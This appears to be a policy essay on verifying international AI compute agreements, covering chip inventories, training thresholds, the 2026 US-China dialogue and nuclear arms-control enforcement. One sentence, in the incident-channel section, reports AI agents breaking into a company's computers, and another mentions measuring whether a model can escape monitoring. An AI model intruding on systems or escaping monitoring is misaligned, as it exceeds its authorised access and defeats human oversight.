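Interviews and whistleblowers provide evidence that does not depend on monitoring hardware. An engineer may know of an undeclared data centre or notice that the official logs omit a large project. Confidential reporting channels need no new technology, so governments could set them up first.

It is uncertain how well whistleblowing would work. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be effective, while Baker and colleagues say that it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people knew of a forbidden run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%, compared with 18% if only 20 people knew. A government running a secret project would choose the most loyal staff and keep the number small. If AI did more of the research, the project would need even fewer people.

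### Four designs compared

The main proposals share most of these links but organise them differently.

| Design | How it is organised | What could start soonest | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers, each meant to check everything on its own | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence | Determined states could probably get around the technical layers until research advances |
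| Scher and Thiergart | Three goals: locate chips, rule out large training runs, confirm that model tests are genuine | Physical inspection of data centres | Most mechanisms need years of research |
| Harack and colleagues | Five families of agreement, with the methods each would need | Pooling resources for a shared project, which is already verifiable | Rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but could be within five years |
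| Shih and colleagues | Three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure | Joint research that both countries trust | Varies by mechanism, and all need more testing |

Baker and colleagues' six layers are security features on the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer has to show whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work obeyed the rule, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether there are chips that nobody declared. A cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect, so a layer that would catch false records 90% of the time but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time offers about 30% protection against a careful government.

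Extra layers help if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each had a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster would together have a 66% chance. But a device attached to a known chip can't reveal an unknown one, so the technical layers all depend on a good inventory of chips. If smuggled chips were never recorded in it, those layers could all fail together, leaving only intelligence and whistleblowers as protection.

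Scher and Thiergart put more weight on access, arguing that letting inspectors into data centres can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. This is probably true, but inspections bring back the trade-off between transparency and security that the technology is meant to reduce. A government could choose between opening its data centres now and waiting several years for a method that reveals less.

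Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, even though they assume that algorithms will improve quickly, developers will be able to spread training over many sites, and armed forces will use AI for secret work. They expect that five years of serious effort would be enough to verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing. But they expect only limited verification for AI in weapons, even after five years, because armies will not let rivals examine their weapons.

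The newest design comes from Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, they start by turning broad aims into specific claims that somebody can check. For example, they would replace "this model is safe", which is too vague, with "this model passed this test before release". Their three approaches correspond roughly to inspections by people and institutions, technical evidence that a claim is true, and controls on the hardware. They are more cautious than Harack and colleagues and give no timetable, but both governments may find it easier to accept a method that researchers from both countries helped to shape.

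### Why a fixed threshold loses force

All these methods need a rule to check, and the easiest to state is a limit on the number of training operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs. But a fixed cap becomes less restrictive each year, because better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations.

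If algorithms become six times as efficient every year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations will take 10^26 ÷ 6^t after t years. The table also shows the results for a threefold annual gain, and the number of chips that could do the work in 96 days.

| Years after the rule begins | Operations needed (sixfold gain) | Chips needed | Operations needed (threefold gain) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
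| 0 | 10^26 | 30,000 | 10^26 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,000 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 830 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,300 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 140 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |

After one year at the sixfold rate, the run would need few enough chips to fall within the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve at a company with 100,000 chips. After three years, the chips that inspectors would have to find would fit in a single room. Faster chips would further reduce the number needed.

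The lower rows may exaggerate the decline. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design cuts the computing needed by a factor of four for a training run of 10^25 operations, but by a factor of only 1.1 for one of 10^20. A group with a few hundred chips might therefore get less than the full sixfold gain.

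The leading companies have already shown that the problem is real. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published an essay on how to measure AI progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run.

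Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss some highly capable models, and that since June the company had recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At a sixfold yearly gain, a threshold ten times lower offsets only about 15 months of progress.

The news worried people who had hoped to build international agreements on compute. On the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN wrote that it "seems like really bad news" for most such proposals. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that a claim about "most" models still allows the strongest ones to have used more compute, and that what matters is how much compute dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also use it to run experiments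 and generate training data. A limit on single training runs can therefore become ineffective while information about a country's total stock of chips remains valuable.

#### What a rule could measure instead

Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Baker and colleagues accept that no regime can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread.

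Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this measure does not capture the effects of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

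Kaplan would combine several measures, including the abilities of the finished model, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much of the research is done by AI. Dean and Larsen would limit the share of compute used to make AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and much of the rest is used to serve customers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would restrict dangerous research as well as training.

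These rules target the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they are harder to check. An inspector can estimate the maximum number of operations from the number of chips and the time available. Testing a model requires access to it, and deciding whether an experiment makes AI more capable requires understanding what the researchers were trying to do. Better rules would therefore make the trusted facility, which does not exist yet, more important.

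### What chip monitoring can miss

#### Training across many sites

Developers can connect several data centres and train one model across them. The 30,000 chips in the example could be split among six buildings with 5,000 each. A developer that is following the rules would usually prefer a few large sites, but one evading a ban would have a reason to spread the work out. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

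One proposal is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and a slow link to the outside that carries 400 kilobytes per second, enough for 100,000 short pieces of text per second at four bytes each. During training, groups of chips have to exchange updates to the model's weights. A full update to a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is two terabytes and would take 58 days to send over the slow link. Training normally needs thousands of updates. Engineers can compress them or send them less often, so the limit would need regular revision, but it starts with a large margin.

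#### Use after training

A rule on training does not cover what people do with the finished model. Further training can also make a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores on the company's index rose from 130 to 140.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of two standard servers with eight H100 chips each. Running thousands of copies at once would still require a large data centre, which inspectors could monitor. But a system built to find thousands of chips would not detect a small group using one copy to plan an attack. Baker and colleagues leave most small-scale use outside their design, partly because checking it would mean intruding on ordinary computers.

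Inspectors could instead try to keep the weights inside a secure data centre and record every use there. This would protect against outsiders only if the developer's security could stop foreign intelligence services from stealing a copy.

#### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Researchers can then study the models, and small companies can use them without paying a large supplier. But after publication, no inspector can find every copy, and a user with modest hardware can train away many of the safeguards. Inspectors with an inventory of the 30,000 chips that trained the model would still not know who was using it. Any test that might justify withholding such a model has to come before its release, while the weights are still in a few known places.

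## Whether governments would accept outside checks on AI

Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres as soon as governments let them in. By December 2026, neither the United States nor China, which together are home to most of the leading AI developers, had agreed to admit them. The two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but each still decided what to tell the other.

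### A bargain over warning

Daley describes a modest agreement that would still need outside checks. In his reference case, the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations and accept monitoring, but neither has to limit the size of its runs. National laws oblige laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that are hard to alter. The two governments jointly run a technical secretariat, which receives a narrow selection of these records, compares them with chip inventories and asks for managed access if something looks wrong. The governments agree beforehand on what would count as a serious breach and what would follow. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would also have to cooperate.

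Each side benefits from fewer surprises. A government that can't see into its rival's laboratories has to guess, and may start a crash programme to match a breakthrough that never happened. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1988, when each promised at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile, so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack. Satellites could detect an unannounced launch, but they can't detect the start of a training run, so Daley's version needs the secretariat.

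Daley sets three conditions for the bargain. Both countries must expect AI development to continue, neither can expect a short lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the losses from an emergency response to a surprise must outweigh the benefit of secrecy. He assumes these conditions without claiming that they hold.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the second condition. Suppose a permanent lead is worth 100 to the country that is ahead and is a loss of 100 to the other. Mutual warning saves each country 5 by avoiding crash programmes and false alarms, but monitoring gives away secrets worth 2.

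| How much secrecy raises the leader's chance of a permanent lead | Leader's net gain from the agreement | Leader's net gain if monitoring revealed no secrets | Other country's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 percentage points | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 percentage points | −7 | −5 | 13 |

The country that is behind always wants the agreement, but the leader wants it only if secrecy would do little to make its lead permanent. Perfect protection for secrets would change the leader's answer in the middle row but not in the last one, so a government that expects to win the race would refuse even with better verification technology.

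American officials often talk as if they hope to win the AI race. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Trump has said that the main thing that matters in the race is beating China. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". That reasoning makes sense for talks, in which a leader gives up almost nothing, but a leader has more to lose from declaring its training runs.

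China's position also fits the table. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Beijing fears American companies will develop powerful tools for cyberattacks and deny them to China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. That fear gives Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication. But Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, and it might lose interest in giving warning if it expected to succeed.

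### How better verification can backfire

Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Suppose China fears espionage and restricts the records it sends to the secretariat. American officials then have less evidence that China is complying. Congressional opponents of the agreement cite the missing evidence and demand stricter checks. Those checks would expose more Chinese secrets, so China becomes even more cautious.

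Better software does not necessarily break this cycle, because a program that can find a hidden training run in a company's records can also find other information in them. Suppose a company reported only its total chip use every two weeks. A rival could still see when a large project began and how often the company's chips broke down. By combining the totals with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers, it might also estimate when the company's next model would be ready. It could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

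Opponents of an agreement can exploit real technical doubts. During the nuclear test-ban talks, scientists worked out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. To avoid detection, the country would have needed suitable rock, a huge secret excavation and no leak of radioactive gas. Critics of a ban assumed that a cheating country would manage all of this, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Daley takes the example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification and expects similar disputes over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect.

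Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this could work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. He also wants the two sides to jointly test each other's doubts before their negotiating positions become fixed. An international group of seismologists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

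The test-ban talks also provide some evidence against Daley's claim. Between 1960 and 1963, the United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections a year to seven, partly because seismologists had become better at distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. But a distant seismometer reveals little except vibrations in the ground. Records from a data centre that serves customers, researchers and the armed forces could reveal much more, so better AI monitoring would probably reduce demands for access only if its instruments revealed as little as seismometers do.

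### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, but China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president.

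Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thought the first meeting might try to settle basic terms such as what defines a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the meeting took place in September during trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Bessent handled AI for the American side. He can discuss chip sales and how companies test their models, but has no authority to open a military data centre to inspectors.

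#### The incident channel

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

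The channel could keep one country from mistaking the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A Chinese expert whose views AI Safety in China summarises warns of this risk. She considers a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and favours narrow steps such as communication about incidents. Berkowitz writes that the governments have not made clear which incidents would justify a warning or what each side would have to report. In November they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

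Even with clear terms, the channel would carry only what a government chose to send. If another group of American AI agents broke into a company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Washington would have to decide whether to tell Beijing about an embarrassing failure that Beijing might never discover. Journalists have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The hotline was useful in several crises, but the Soviet Union did not accept military inspectors on its territory until 1986.

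#### The outcome in November

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would move forward when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The main result Bessent reported from Shenzhen was an understanding about military AI. He said both leaders wanted a human to take part in any decision to launch a major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. Compliance would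 also be exceptionally hard to verify. A foreign observer who sees a missile strike can't tell whether an officer weighed the evidence or merely approved what the software recommended, and a government could remove the officer's role with a software update.

Trump also told the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

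None of these steps gives an outsider the right to check anything.

| Step | What a government has to reveal | Who can check it | Position of the United States and China in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Whatever it chooses to discuss | Nobody | Agreed, first session in September |
| Incident channel | Incidents that it decides to report | Nobody | Agreed in principle, terms unclear |
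| Human role in military decisions | Nothing | Nobody | Announced by Bessent, details unexplained |
| Advance notice of large training runs | When and where the runs take place | A joint secretariat, through records | No agreement |
| Inspection | Chips, records or sites | Foreign or international inspectors | No agreement |

Participants on both sides defend small steps as the best that two governments that distrust each other can manage. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, said that the dialogue depends on mutual interest because the governments do not trust each other. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Small steps can also fail. If the two governments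 spend years discussing definitions, algorithms may improve so much that inspectors have fewer large training runs to look for.

### The UN and Paris initiatives

Other governments have asked for more than Washington and Beijing have agreed to. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He can't oblige any state to join it. Trump had rejected global regulation four days earlier, and the United States could veto any attempt to impose it through the Security Council.

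Two weeks before Guterres spoke, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

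The Paris Call comes closer to accepting outside checks than the American-Chinese dialogue does, because its signers accept some role for outside testers, though the words "where appropriate" leave the decision with the company. The absence of both leading powers is a larger weakness, since neither would slow down or open its laboratories because France and Canada had promised to. Google and Meta are also absent, but they had signed Trump's accord in September, so they don't necessarily oppose every outside check and may prefer one in which they hire the auditor.

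A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said on 16 November that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). She was answering a question about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Beijing could raise the same objection to an inspectorate that America's allies had designed without China.

### Proposals that go further

#### The request from AI developers' staff

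Some of the strongest pressure for a verifiable limit has come from inside the AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world control the speed of automated AI research. By early August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, his colleagues Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

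The signers' reasoning resembles Drexler's account of a race, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They believe that AI could soon automate much of AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. Each company and country faces strong pressure not to slow down alone. The signers therefore want companies and countries to have the option of slowing down together, which requires a way for each to check that the others have slowed too.

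The signatories did not ask for an immediate pause, a treaty or inspectors. The list of names is long partly because many people can support developing tools while disagreeing about when to use them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Companies could start now by testing ways to audit each other's computing records.

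The signers know the technology well and stand to lose something by slowing down, so their concern is worth taking seriously. They also have their own interests, since established companies might find it easier to meet new requirements than their smaller competitors would. Rules that governments can verify may also restrict models that anyone can download. Days before the statement appeared, most major technology companies had signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. An industry that supports both causes will have to decide what to do when they conflict.

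#### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would cap training runs and restrict dangerous research. An international technical body would monitor compliance for all members. The United States and China would each also run their own verification, based on their intelligence services.

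This arrangement reduces the need to trust the international body. If American or Chinese officials suspected that it had missed something, they could look for themselves. The draft borrows a rule from the superpowers' missile treaties that bars each side from interfering with the other's satellites and sensors. It also encourages people inside each country to report violations, because satellites alone would miss too much. The IAEA has benefited from a similar mix of sources, since some of its early evidence about Iran's undeclared enrichment came from governments.

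The draft treaty requires much more of its members than Daley's reference case. A government that joined would give up capabilities it could otherwise have built, and a single government that cheated successfully might gain a large advantage over all those that complied, so verification would have to be stricter. Verification could be less certain under Daley's version, because a country that failed to detect one undeclared run would lose some warning time but would still be free to develop AI itself. That makes Daley's version easier for governments to accept, but much less useful if the danger comes from AI progress itself.

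### Objections to outside checks

#### Lost advantage

The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China is behind in leading AI models and the hardware to run them, so it benefits from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. The institute also argues that methods for counting and capping weapons are poorly suited to AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the contest is over industrial strength.

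How strong this objection is depends on the rule. Suppose the largest American training run uses 10^27 operations and the largest Chinese one 10^26. A common ceiling of 10^27 would stop the American developer from going further and let the Chinese one catch up. A freeze at current levels would preserve the tenfold gap, and China would have the same reason to refuse it that the Soviet Union had in 1964. Negotiators of a treaty on caps would have to find terms between the two. Daley's bargain avoids the problem because it limits neither country, although the leading country would still lose the benefit of surprise.

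#### Espionage

A company facing inspection mainly wants to protect its weights, data and methods, and a facility that both sides trust could in principle keep those hidden. A government also has to worry about its data centres as military assets. An inspector might learn which sites support intelligence work, where the bottlenecks are, and how fast the country could redirect its chips in a war. Cryptography offers less protection here, since a visitor can learn some of this by seeing the buildings and cables.

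#### Concentrated power

Inspectors who decide which training runs may go ahead would hold power over a technology that most of the economy uses. If the United States and China controlled the system, they could use safety rules to keep other countries from catching up. India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds. A government that received records of every large computing job could also use them against domestic companies or critics it disliked.

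Daley's secretariat would be less dangerous in this respect, since it could ask questions about a run but could not forbid one. Negotiators could also limit the rules to clusters of thousands of chips, give smaller countries seats on the governing board and require inspectors to delete records after a fixed time. These protections would become harder to keep as algorithms improved, because inspectors would need to watch smaller and more ordinary computers.

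#### Weak evidence of danger

Governments negotiated over nuclear weapons after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress. A government might reasonably refuse to give up military secrets or economic growth to prevent a harm that experts still dispute.

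This is a better argument against a strict cap than against preparing to verify one. The necessary hardware and joint testing could take years, so a government that waited for a disaster before starting might be unable to check an agreement when it wanted one. The tools would also have commercial uses. Lawfare notes that people and countries are less likely to buy AI products they can't trust, and that independent scrutiny could help a company sell its products. But preparation also carries some risk, because a later government could use a monitoring system built for emergencies as a means of control.

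### Chip controls: restraint without consent

The United States already restrains Chinese AI development without China's consent. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and they need a licence to sell the better ones to Chinese buyers. In November 2026, the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne. Chinese companies could partly avoid the limits by renting computing power from data centres in other countries.

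A new American rule aims to close that route. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

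Licensing works because the American government regulates the seller, which requires no access to Chinese territory. But regulating the seller gives Washington no right to see what Chinese laboratories do with the chips they have. Trump and Xi left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent said that competition over the technology would not affect the understanding on military AI. That is plausible for a promise nobody can check, but an agreement to count chips would be hard to separate from the dispute over who may own them.

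US export controls on AI chips could help a later agreement in two ways. Exporters and data centres have to keep records of where the chips went, and inspectors could use these records to start an inventory. The United States could also offer Chinese companies better chips in return for accepting location checks and visits, much as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty got access to nuclear technology in return for accepting safeguards.

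Long-lasting controls could weaken both advantages. Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips. Chips from Chinese factories would never appear in American sales records, and a country that could make enough of them would not need to grant access in exchange for Nvidia's. Smuggling creates another gap, since owners could not declare smuggled chips to a secretariat without admitting how they got them. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date.

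The chip controls also affect whether each side wants a deal. If they gave the United States a lead that its officials expected to last, Washington would have little reason to give warning of its own training runs. If they only slowed China, both governments might still prefer an agreement, but only if Beijing believed that accepting checks would get the controls eased. Iraq's leaders stopped cooperating fully with inspectors partly because they thought sanctions would continue whatever they did. The United States could avoid that problem by stating which chip controls it would lift in return for which kinds of access. In November Bessent instead praised Trump's "very firm line" on chip sales and said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

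## What happens after a breach is found

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" Governments negotiating a nuclear test ban were arguing mostly about how to detect cheating, and Iklé, who later ran the US disarmament agency, thought they were neglecting what would happen after they detected it. Even a very high chance of detection, he wrote, would not deter a government that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, concluded that forty years of treaties had hardly changed the problem.

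*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) examines the consequences a country might face for cheating. Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public soon forgets. The injured country might stay quiet to protect policies it cares about more. It might also take "restorative" military measures, such as resuming its own tests, which put both sides roughly where they would have been without a treaty. Iklé described the cheat's view of that prospect as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Only measures that go further leave the cheat worse off, but they also require the injured country to buy more weapons and accept a more dangerous rivalry.

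### When punishment deters

Iklé's argument can be written as a simple condition. Let d be the chance that others detect a violation, and r the chance that they respond once they have detected it. The cheat gains g if it escapes punishment and loses c if it does not. On average, cheating is worth:

(1 − d × r) × g − d × r × c

Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which means:

d × r > g ÷ (g + c)

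Suppose a violator gains 10 (g) if it goes unpunished and loses 20 (c) if it is caught and punished. A violator then loses on average only if the chance of both detection and response exceeds one third. If inspectors catch 90% of violations but governments respond to only 30% of those, that chance is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the violator still gains 1.9 on average.

| Situation | d | r | d × r | Must exceed | Does it deter? |
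|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (g = 10, c = 20) | 90% | 30% | 0.27 | 0.33 | No |
| Perfect inspection | 100% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.33 | No |
| Firmer response | 90% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Heavier penalty (c = 30) | 90% | 30% | 0.27 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Response that only restores the balance (c = 0) | 90% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 | No |
| Much larger prize (g = 100, c = 20) | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.83 | No |

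Better inspection cannot fix the starting case, because d × r would be only 0.30 even with perfect inspectors. A modest increase in governments' willingness to act would fix it.

The condition assumes that honest states go unpunished. If an honest state also faces a 10% chance of the penalty, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.40, because honesty is now less attractive. A state that expects the same punishment whatever it does, as Iraq's leaders largely did by the late 1990s, has no reason to comply.

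Detecting a violation and deciding how to respond must also take less than the breakout time, and sanctions need further months or years to hurt. If inspectors take one month to notice a violation and governments take three to agree on what to do, they can act in time against a state that needs a year to build a weapon, but not against one that needs three months. Delay also weakens deterrence. Punishing a state becomes more dangerous after it has the weapon, so r falls.

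### How a case stalls

Governments first have to agree on the evidence. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, citing villagers' reports of a sticky "yellow rain". Independent scientists found that many of the samples were full of pollen and were probably bee droppings. Roberts says the episode led many American allies to doubt Washington's evidence in later cases. He adds that governments can find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it, since accepting it would mean helping to punish the violator.

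In nuclear cases, the IAEA's 35-member board then votes, on political as well as technical grounds, on whether to declare a state non-compliant. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance, partly because South Korea had disclosed the work and was cooperating. Iran has complained of a double standard ever since.

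The board can report a finding to the UN Security Council, which may demand a remedy, impose sanctions or authorise force. Nine of the Council's fifteen members must agree, and any of the five permanent members can veto. Baruch had tried to remove that weakness in 1946. In June 2011 the board reported Syria over the reactor that Israel had bombed, but Russia and China opposed any action and the Council took none. Six years later Russia used its veto to end the mandate of a team that had blamed the Syrian government for a nerve-gas attack, which protected its ally from investigation as well as punishment.

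Governments may also do nothing about a breach that does not threaten them. In the 1990s, according to Roberts, Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members little in Iraq's. The permanent members of the UN Security Council had declared in 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to peace. But within a few years some of them wanted to resume the oil trade with Iraq, and they suspected that the United States would keep sanctions in place until Saddam Hussein fell. Roberts found few cases in which outsiders had restored compliance without a change of regime.

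### North Korea leaves the treaty

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, soon after the IAEA asked for a special inspection. The Security Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, in return for talks with the United States.

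The talks produced the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring, and the United States promised to arrange two power reactors and deliveries of fuel oil. The American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, later credited sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea, although China had made clear that it opposed them. The freeze held for eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the oil deliveries stopped the next month. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor.

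On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the following day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Other members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and chairs of later treaty meetings avoided the question by keeping North Korea's nameplate out of sight.

The IAEA's board reported North Korea's case to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea 44 months later, on 14 October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. North Korea already held spent fuel from which it could extract plutonium within months.

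Few governments had a response they were willing to use. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, which made air strikes very risky, and China feared that strong economic pressure would cause its neighbour to collapse. North Korea's leaders also seem to have regarded the bomb as essential to their survival. The Council tightened the sanctions until 2017, eventually banning North Korea's coal and textile exports and limiting its oil imports, but North Korea carried out five more tests over that period. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions. In 2024 Russia used its veto to disband the panel of experts that monitored compliance with the existing ones.

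### Iran

The Security Council moved faster against Iran. It imposed sanctions in December 2006, ten months after the IAEA's board reported Iran to it, and tightened them three times by 2010. American and European measures against Iran's oil and banks did more economic damage and helped bring about serious negotiations.

#### A deal with the veto reversed

On 14 July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to stockpile no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium for fifteen years, and it accepted wider inspections. The other countries lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran had needed two or three months to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, and that the deal lengthened this to about a year. Building the weapon would have taken longer.

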